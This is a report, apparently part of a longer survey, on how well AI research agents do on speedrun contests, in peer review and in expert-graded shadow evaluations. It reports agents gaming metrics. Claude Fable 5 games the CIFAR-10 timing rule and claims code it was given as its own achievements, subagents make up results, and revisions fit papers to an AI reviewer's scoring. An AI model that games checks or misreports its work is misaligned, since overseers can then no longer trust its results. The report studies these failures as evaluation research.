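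The researchers suspect that they caused the weak result by asking the large model only for a one-word choice between two answers, without letting it reason first. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them, which could also explain the result. One failed trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

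Records from a public contest are harder for agents to beat than the results of a week of tuning. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss in the shortest time on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. One of their inventions, a training method called Muon, has since been used to train much larger models.

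METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, classified these records in April 2026 by how original their ideas were. Four of the 77 credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four were real improvements, and one agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. None contained a deep new idea, but neither did most recent human records. The contest's history doesn't include how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing they used, so it can't show how independently the agents worked.

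METR (2026) then ran its own test with six models, published in July. Each agent started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and computing. The scores rose during every run. METR then reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times and found that the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise. A real speed-up of about 1.5% remained for Claude Opus 4.8, and about 1% for GPT-5.5.

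METR estimated how much people would have to spend for the same gain. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and humans make equal progress. Below that budget the agent makes more progress, and above it humans do. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model suggested that each 1% of speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. On that basis, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

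These horizons depend heavily on a guess about how much it costs people to achieve a 1% gain. If it costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speed-up doesn't depend on that guess, and it amounts to one or two typical human contributions.

METR also had the contest's maintainer review the changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of the verified speed-up for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target, which satisfies the rule but doesn't help anyone who wants a better way to train a model. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the data-loading code, and described most of the agents' other work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

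### Agents with and without other people's ideas

Another track of the same contest counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's weights) and some related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of work on this track by Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The agents carried out about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. Claude Code's best recipe needed 2,930 steps and Codex's needed 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

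People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when agents broke the contest's rules, fixated on one method or needed a restart. Early on, people had to explain to the agents that the goal was to keep improving after each record, although the written instructions already covered this. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions and spent about 22 hours idle in its first session. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

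The agents also depended on a steady supply of human ideas. They could read the public submissions, and much of their best work combined and tuned other people's methods. Claude Code picked up one important ingredient mainly because someone had restarted it, which prompted it to look at the latest submissions. Prime Intellect also tried requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, and under that rule neither agent improved on the baseline.

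In August, Prime Intellect ran a larger test, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, without internet access. It covered 18 models in 153 runs, some lasting more than a week, and agents that got stuck received an automatic message to carry on. The agents started with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by a human at that point was 2,600 steps. The table gives the best run for some of the models.

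| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

In May, GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps with access to other people's submissions and with people watching over it. In August, working alone and offline, it reached 3,234. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the August run lasted only about a day and had to pass a slightly stricter test. But that test adds only about 40 steps to the baseline, so much of the difference probably comes from the extra time and human help in May.

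Fable 5 got much further without ideas from the internet or advice from a person. Its methods still resembled ones in the literature, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. The company isn't sure whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards small adjustments.

Nearly all the models found the same good ideas but differed mostly in how they handled noisy results. Weaker models abandoned an idea after a bad result on one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. An agent that strictly followed autoresearch's rule of making one change at a time would have reverted both.

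To guard against lucky records, Prime Intellect required eight runs on fixed seeds with an average loss below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target of 3.28. A recipe that just misses the target has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing this test. But if an agent submitted 100 such recipes, the chance that at least one would pass is nearly 10%.

The model ranking also has some selection noise. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5's lead is much larger than that, but the 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is very weak evidence of which model is better.

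### Gaming the clock on CIFAR-10

An AI monitor that checked the August runs every hour found no cheating, but Prime Intellect had already closed the loopholes that agents used in earlier experiments. A contest with a more open timing rule went differently. In that contest, agents had to train a network to classify the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible on one A100 GPU. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

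Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Fable 5 cut it to 1.83 seconds, and the organisers confirmed the 7.6% gain by running the program 200 times. The main improvement was to train on shrunken images first and move to full size later. This is a standard trick on larger image datasets, but nobody had used it in the contest. Opus 4.8 had listed the same idea in one of its runs, then dropped it on the mistaken grounds that existing methods already used it.

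The timing program had recorded a much larger gain of 22% for Fable 5. Some of that came from specification gaming, or reward hacking. Fable 5 prepared the training images before the clock started, although the baseline's time included this work. It submitted many copies of the same program, altered just enough to count as separate entries, to improve the chance that one would run on a faster machine. It also made the program wait 60 seconds before each timed run so that the GPU could cool down.

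In its notes, Fable 5 separated these tricks from what it called "genuine" speed-ups. It often turned to them after it had declared the work finished and an automatic message had told it to keep improving. Such messages are meant to stop agents from giving up too early, but they may push an agent towards dishonest methods once it runs out of honest ideas.

Its final reports weren't reliable either. In one run the agent had made no real improvement, but its report listed parts of the program it had been given as its own achievements. The organisers had to take its solutions apart and time the pieces separately to find out what had worked, so the run needed a good deal of human help afterwards, though it had needed little while it was going on.

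### Agents that improve agents

Some developers now build checks of this kind into the search. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that tests promising results for reward hacking and random variation before counting them as progress. The company reports record results on three tasks, including training small models quickly.

AIDE², from the company Weco, applies a similar check to the design of the agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an inner loop in which an agent improves code against a measurable target, much as in autoresearch. An outer loop rewrites that agent's scaffold to make it a more efficient researcher, and accepts a rewrite only if the new agent does better on held-out data.

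In one eight-day run without human involvement, AIDE² found seven successive improvements. It did work that people did in the other projects, where they wrote the scaffold and adjusted it when agents got stuck. People still chose the tasks, the measure of efficiency and the test for accepting a change. The held-out data help guard against accepting an agent that does well only on its practice problems, but when many rewrites are judged on the same data, some could still pass by chance.

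The run also reduced reward hacking, although the outer loop wasn't optimizing for this. On a separate family of tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32%, below the 39% of a human-engineered agent. One possible reason is that gains from cheating often fail to carry over to held-out data, so the outer loop tends to reject agents that rely on them. A rate of 32% is still far too high to accept such an agent's results without inspecting how it got them.

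## AI-written papers in peer review

Researchers usually rely on peer review to judge whether a question was worth asking and whether an argument holds, since a grading program's score can't settle either. In peer review, other specialists read a paper and recommend that a conference or journal accept or reject it. The most prestigious venues in machine learning are large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Smaller workshops held alongside them take more exploratory work and accept a larger share of submissions. Developers of research agents value acceptance because the reviewers had no part in building the agent.

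### The AI Scientist

The best-documented attempt involved The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the system. People wrote that article, but the system itself wrote a separate, short workshop paper that also passed peer review.

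The AI Scientist works in four phases. First, a language model proposes ideas within a field the user names, each with a plan for testing it, and discards any that look too much like published work. The system then writes code, runs experiments and keeps notes on the results. Next, it uses the notes to fill in a conference template section by section, and searches the literature for papers to cite. Finally, an AI reviewer judges the manuscript.

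The original version, from *The AI Scientist* (2024), starts from a human-written code template, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. It plans up to five experiments and edits the template to run them one after another. If an experiment crashes, the system can retry it up to four times.

The version from *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) writes its own starting code and searches a tree of experiments. Each node holds one attempt, with its plan, script, results and plots. The system adds nodes by trying to fix attempts that crashed or improve experiments that worked. The search has four stages: get a prototype running, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and remove parts of the method to see which mattered. After each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts there. The system can backtrack somewhat within a stage, but the stages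 run in one direction, so the search doesn't return to the original idea.

### An AI reviewer that errs on the generous side

Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer to judge many papers cheaply. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini model the text of a paper and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, and collects five reviews. The same model then acts as the senior reviewer, using the five reviews to accept or reject the paper.

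They measured its accuracy by comparing its decisions with ICLR's real ones. Their human benchmark came from a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees independently judged the same papers, so the benchmark measures how well one committee's decisions predict the other's.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
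| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing gives about 50%. The 2025 papers are the more reliable test because o4-mini can't have seen the decisions on them in training.

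The Automated Reviewer matches the human committee on this measure, but it accepts about half of the bad papers, whereas the committee rejects about half of the good ones. If a conference accepts 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, the error rates in the last column imply that the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62%. More than half of those would be papers the conference rejected. This is a serious weakness in a tool for judging agents' papers, many of which may be bad.

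The prompt's wording also strongly affects how many papers the AI reviewer accepts. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the version of the *Nature* paper with its supplement, reports that the reviewer accepted 88% of the papers that people had rejected when told to accept if uncertain, and 18% when told to reject if uncertain. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test of the 2024 system, found that its reviewer was far too harsh, rejecting nine of ten human papers, at least four of which people had accepted.

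### Stronger models and higher scores

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist had produced with different language models, from GPT-4 to models released in mid-2025. Papers produced with newer models got higher scores, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law" and expects future versions to be much more capable.

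Each model's score is an average over only three or six papers, all based on three ideas. Scores also rose when the tree search could run more experiments. Each point in that comparison combines 30 reviews, but they are repeated reviews of just six papers, so they measure the reviewer's consistency more than the system's.

Newer models write better code, as the benchmarks in earlier sections show, so some of the improvement is probably real. But they also write more polished prose, and the Automated Reviewer reads only the manuscript, so it can't distinguish a better experiment from a better description of one.

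### Three papers at a workshop

The team also submitted three of the system's papers for human review at an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which collects ideas that failed to work as hoped. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw any paper that got in. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

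The researchers themselves chose the three papers. The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal* reported that people only provided the topic and selected the most promising papers, but selecting them took a lot of work. The system generated 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. For the paper that passed peer review, people picked one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and tested the hypothesis, and whether the manuscript had broken citations or missing figures. For another paper, on detecting crop pests, they also found the dataset and rewrote the prompt to steer the system towards practical uses.

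Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others and at greater total cost. Somebody would still have had to find them among the rest, though. Because nobody edited the text, the test shows that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but not that it can tell which of its papers is acceptable. The Automated Reviewer rejected all three until the researchers adjusted its prompt to a workshop's standards, and then it accepted the same one as the human reviewers.

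The successful paper tested whether a penalty on abrupt changes inside a small neural network would help it handle new arithmetic expressions, and reported that it didn't. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so the test was a poor measure of how the network handled new cases. The paper was also unclear about where the penalty applied. The penalty acted on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input, but one reviewer understood it to act on the hidden state, the network's running memory of the sequence. That reviewer gave the paper a 7, the highest of its three scores.

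These mistakes are hard to catch from a manuscript alone, which is a good reason to give reviewers the code and logs too. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* recommends against taking the system's papers at face value and suggests treating them as hints of ideas for researchers to follow up.

### Why the number of rejections matters

A developer that submits several papers has several chances of success. If each paper has a probability *p* of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance from *n* papers is

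1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance for each paper | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Selective conferences typically accept about 20% of submissions. At that rate, three average submissions would have about a 50% chance of at least one acceptance. At the workshop's 70% rate, the chance would be 97%. One acceptance out of three is therefore very weak evidence that The AI Scientist's papers were better than the average submission. It also isn't strong evidence that they were worse, since three average papers would earn one acceptance or none about 22% of the time.

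Readers can work this out because the team disclosed both rejections and stated that they had submitted to no other venue. Without that disclosure, outsiders couldn't tell how many papers had been submitted. A system whose papers each have a 5% chance of acceptance would need 45 submissions for a 90% chance of at least one acceptance. The template version of The AI Scientist spent about $10 to $15 on a paper, so all 45 would cost less than $700. A person who needs months to write a paper can't submit enough of them to rely on such low odds.

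### Zochi at ACL 2025

Zochi, from the company Intology, passed a harder test when ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main programme. ACL (2025) reports more than 8,300 submissions that year and 1,700 acceptances for the main conference, or about 20%. Intology's announcement, *zochi publishes a paper*, gives the paper's final review score as 4, which placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

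The company submitted only one paper, so undisclosed rejections of other papers can't explain the result. But it chose that paper because it thought the contribution was valuable, and ICLR workshops had already accepted an earlier version.

Intology describes Zochi as the first AI system to pass peer review at this level "independently", but people did a fair amount of the work. They gave Zochi its general research area, made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected small errors in the writing. Before submission, they did several rounds of internal review and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the rebuttal, the authors' reply to the reviewers' criticisms, without using Zochi.

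The checking matters more than the figures because that step might have exposed the overlapping data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper. The rebuttal matters too, since a good reply can get a borderline paper accepted, and writing one requires knowing what the results do and don't support. The acceptance is good evidence that Zochi and its makers could together produce a strong conference paper, but it doesn't show whether Zochi could have defended the paper alone. The AI Scientist's test doesn't settle that question either, because the workshop had no rebuttal stage.

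### ScientistTwo and the AI reviewers

By September 2026, the claims had become much stronger. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose papers get higher average ratings from AI reviewers than human-written papers do.

ScientistTwo starts from a paper that a leading conference has already accepted. It reproduces the paper's results, looks for limitations, tests ideas for beating the method, and writes up the best one. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer then scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, ScientistTwo runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper. The process takes two to three days and costs about $3,765 per paper. Of 107 attempts, 86 produced an improved method and a paper.

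Because ScholarPeer helps shape the papers, its scores are a biased measure of their quality. Nam and colleagues therefore also used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions. The table compares the average ratings of the human papers with those of the papers ScientistTwo built on them.

| Source of the human papers | ScholarPeer: human | ScholarPeer: ScientistTwo | Stanford: human | Stanford: ScientistTwo |
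|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICLR 2026 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 6.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

ScholarPeer rates ScientistTwo higher in every comparison. The Stanford reviewer gives it almost no lead for NeurIPS and a lead that depends on a handful of papers for ICLR. It places ScientistTwo clearly behind the ICML spotlights, which are papers the conference selected as especially good.

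An experiment with the revision process suggests why the two reviewers differ. On the ICML problems, one round of revision raised the average ScholarPeer rating from 5.2 to 6.9 and the Stanford rating from 5.6 to 5.8. A second round raised the ScholarPeer rating to 7.6 but lowered the Stanford rating to 5.7. The first round seems to have improved the papers a little, but the second seems mostly to have fitted them to ScholarPeer's scoring, much as the agents in long runs learned to exploit their metrics.

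The comparison also leaves out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed. The Stanford reviewer would accept 72% of the 86 finished papers. That is 62 papers, or 58% of the 107 problems, compared with 94 of the 107 human papers, or 88%. Nam and colleagues chose this standard, which is demanding because the human papers had already passed real peer review.

Agreement between AI reviewers is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. A reviewing agent running on GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of quality, 60.0% to 48.2%. But the AI reviews overlapped with one another far more than the human reviews did, so if one AI reviewer misses a fault, the next is more likely to miss it too. The study recommends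 using AI reviewers to assist human reviewers, not replace them.

Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced human reviewers compare 33 of the ScientistTwo papers with human ones. On a scale where 3 means equal, the average overall rating was 3.0. The reviewers preferred ScientistTwo's choice of benchmarks and baselines (3.5) and very slightly preferred the human methods (2.9). This is better evidence than the AI ratings, and an impressive result for a system that works without human intervention. It shows that ScientistTwo can extend a successful paper and present the result about as well as people do. It is much weaker evidence about whether the system could have written the original paper, because people had already found the problem, built a working method and released the code. Shadow evaluations, in which agents tackle the questions of unpublished papers, come closer to testing that.

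### When two committees judge the same paper

Even human reviewers are an unreliable standard, as NeurIPS has shown twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports on a 2014 experiment in which two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. A different committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

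*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports on a much larger repeat, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the actual rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. One recommended 29 papers for oral or spotlight presentation and the other recommended 25, with only three in common.

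Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and 48% of responses to a follow-up survey gave this as the reason for the split. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations.

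So a single acceptance, like Zochi's, is a noisy signal of quality. These experiments also make the Automated Reviewer's "human-level" accuracy less impressive, because they show that human reviewers are not very accurate.

One objection is that human papers go through the same imperfect peer review, so it seems unfair to count acceptance as evidence of quality for a doctoral student but not for an agent. Human papers contain plenty of errors too. ACL found that more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 conference cited literature that doesn't exist. Reviewers had missed the fake references, whether a person or a language model had invented them.

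The reply is right that nobody should expect AI-written papers to be perfect, but peer review was never the only filter on human work. People who spend months on a paper have reason to drop a weak idea early, and they risk their reputations if the results are wrong. Reviewers can usually assume that the authors ran the experiments and understood them. An agent's paper comes with fewer of these assurances unless people have checked it, as Intology's staff did.

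Inconsistent review decisions become a bigger problem as the number of submissions grows. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, so if someone sent 100 such papers to a new committee, about 15 would get in. That is a small problem when each paper takes months of work, but a much bigger one when software can write a new batch in a week.

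### The load on reviewers

The volume of papers is already straining the people who screen and process them. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the site where most machine-learning researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, limited every submitter to two new papers a month. ArXiv doesn't do full peer review, but volunteer moderators screen submissions. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that people could once write papers only so fast, and moderators stepped in only when someone went well beyond that practical limit. AI tools have removed it. The site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the 20,569 it received two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

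The totals don't show how many of these papers came from research agents. ArXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool, and many of the extra papers may be ordinary studies that people finished faster. Avasthi (2026) therefore objects to the cap, arguing that it ties the amount of science that enters the record to the time volunteers can spare and counts rejected submissions towards the limit. The cap does hold back careful authors along with careless ones. However, The AI Scientist takes at most about 15 hours to produce a paper, so one copy running continuously could use up a person's yearly allowance of 24 submissions in about 15 days.

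## Open-ended research graded by experts

A conference reviewer may spend only a few hours on a paper and may never have thought about its question before. Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who had already spent months on the question, so they recruited researchers with unpublished papers. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper about it. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then grade the agent's as they would a conference submission.

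Having experts grade open-ended research avoids some of the problems with benchmarks and peer review. The agent can't have memorised the findings and can't look them up, it has no metric to optimise, and the graders know the subject well enough to tell a real advance from a plausible one. Many people expect to use research agents in a similar way, by handing over a whole project and then judging whether the result helps. But the method takes a lot of experts' time, and Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers.

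### The two projects

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was the question about alarms for TabPFN and related models. The other was about personas, which are stable patterns in a language model's behaviour, such as formality or caution. If someone trains a model on formal text and subtracts the original weights from the new ones, the difference acts as a direction that makes the model more formal. The agent had to find out whether such directions could control different traits separately. It needed a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and at least one test of whether the directions changed a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

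Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. The original authors helped set budgets meant to be enough for the question. Besides the reviewing subagent, the agents could send drafts to three outside AI reviewers: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink.

People asked for a more readable rewrite. They also extended the deadline from five days to six, because both agents had submitted drafts that the agents' own reviews rated "Weak Reject", along with plans for what they would do with more time. When a bug crashed OpenClaw, a human-written patch restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its project files, but the agent lost some context each time. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run. The TabPFN paper scored lower, but both papers failed in much the same ways, so the crashes probably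 weren't the main cause of the failures.

### Two clear rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded the TabPFN paper.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
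| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Africa mainly objected to how the agent chose and measured the traits. It studied five (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), which it seemed to have picked by hand, and the results didn't hold up when it expanded the set to ten. To measure a trait, it counted how many of the model's words appeared on a list of words typical of that trait. But it had trained the model on text full of such words, so a high count might show only that the model had learned some vocabulary. Africa also couldn't see what the method was for, because the agent's main result was that changing the weights worked no better than activation steering, an existing technique that adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs.

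Nguyen's main objection was that the paper concluded no signal could work after only a few had failed. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions, which Nguyen thought was either an existing method or part of another one. The paper's two descriptions of the alarm contradicted each other. The alarm beat two established methods on artificial changes to the data, but on real changes its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. (AUROC is the chance that the alarm rates a harmful change above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The comparison on artificial changes may also have been unfair, because the agent wrote its own version of one of the established methods instead of using the original public code.

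The reviews included some praise. Both teams of authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. In Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tested don't work, so the agent was probably right about those and wrong only to generalise from them. Nguyen also praised how openly the paper stated its limitations.

Africa thought one finding might be significant. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The agent found that a model could pick up the style of the harmful answers without the bad behaviour. However, Africa suspected that the agent had failed to produce bad behaviour because its training sets were small and poorly designed, so this finding needs a better test too.

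### What the agents did without help

The agents did nearly all of the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments on rented GPUs, collected outside reviews through the web and email, and produced complete manuscripts. When four of its rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The OpenClaw bug was the only technical problem that required human help.

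The agents also checked their important results. The personas agent tested a rival method with the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. In the TabPFN run, repeating the experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the paper's negative conclusion. That would have made the paper more exciting, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

The agents' presentation was much weaker. The personas paper had no charts in its main text and cited 16 works, while the human paper had 15 figures and cited 52. The TabPFN paper cited 36 works to the human paper's 69. Both of the agents' papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

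### Where the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires, part of what researchers often call research taste. The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. When a quick test of one method gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In the TabPFN run, the agent made artificial changes to real tables and used data with real changes only in a final set of experiments.

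The agents were also uncreative when a research design ran into trouble. Their initial ideas were good, but when a test failed, they rarely thought of a stronger test or a different way to frame the question, and instead moved on to something less ambitious. Africa observed that the personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so their habit of rejecting ideas after small, weak tests led them towards their least interesting ones.

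Backtracking was a related problem. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had over 100 hours left, enough to start again several times, but it settled on a paper about why the approach couldn't work and never seriously reconsidered. For a fresh start, it could have given the problem to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it rarely did this, even though it routinely used subagents for other jobs.

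The agents also used their resources badly. The personas agent spent just over a third of its budget for model calls, and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what was left. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and so don't account for being able to reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

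Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions, including the rules on exploration and length. Each agent could also use one $60 review from refine.ink, the strongest reviewing tool available to it, but only one did.

Some of these failures look much easier to fix than others. A simple program can count pages, or restart an agent that stops early. It is harder to see what software would make an agent notice that its five traits are arbitrary, or think of a better experiment when the first one fails. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause of this last problem. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they reasoned badly or became locked into an early belief.

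### Criticism the agents couldn't use

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing subagents never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the criticisms that the experts made later. The TabPFN agent's final self-review included the criticism that failing with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection. The personas agent's reviewer called the traits "hand-picked" and questioned whether a fixed word list could measure verbosity.

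But the agents answered serious criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. If a reviewer says that five hand-picked traits can't support a general conclusion, a researcher can choose the traits in a more principled way and rerun the experiments, but the agent can instead just write that its conclusion applies only to those five. This makes the paper more accurate but no more useful, and after ten rounds the prose becomes very hard to read. This process probably caused the heavy hedging that Africa complained about.

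Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The reviews were also too lenient. They mostly rated papers "Weak Reject" when the experts rejected them outright, which may have suggested that a few more repairs would be enough.

The agents also handled disagreement between reviewers badly. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts and the other tools were far less positive, but both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports. The same tool supplied the independent ratings of ScientistTwo's papers, so their 72% acceptance rate may be generous. A lenient reviewer can still be useful for comparing sets of papers.

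Kirgis and colleagues think these results suggest that models are better at recognising a bad paper than at writing a good one. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. To find out whether these reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, someone would have to give them good papers on equally unfamiliar questions.

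### Reward hacking and misreported results

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which is surprising given the many tricks that agents used in long runs against a metric. They examined the raw model calls and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. One explanation is that the agents had no metric to improve, though they did have reviewers to please and still didn't invent results.

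Subagents were less reliable. In five cases, a subagent made up or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before they reached the final papers, but it had explicit instructions to double-check its subagents' work. An agent without those instructions might well have missed some. In a separate security lapse, one agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

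The finding also depends on a fairly narrow definition of reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues counted only papers that would trick a reviewer into a high score. Some collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result is similar to reward hacking, because it gives the agent a finished paper without solving the problem.

### A second model and a different scaffold

One objection is that the scaffold limited the model's performance. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news report, mentions outside criticism that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would solve some of the problems.

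To test this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. They also added a loop that checked whether the agent had stopped early. If the agent still had time and money left, another copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the paper, and the agent received the review and had to continue working.

This agent used its whole $3,000 of credit for model calls in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen method at scale and only a few hundred dollars for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and no new contribution. However, the agent found a dataset with real changes in it, recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

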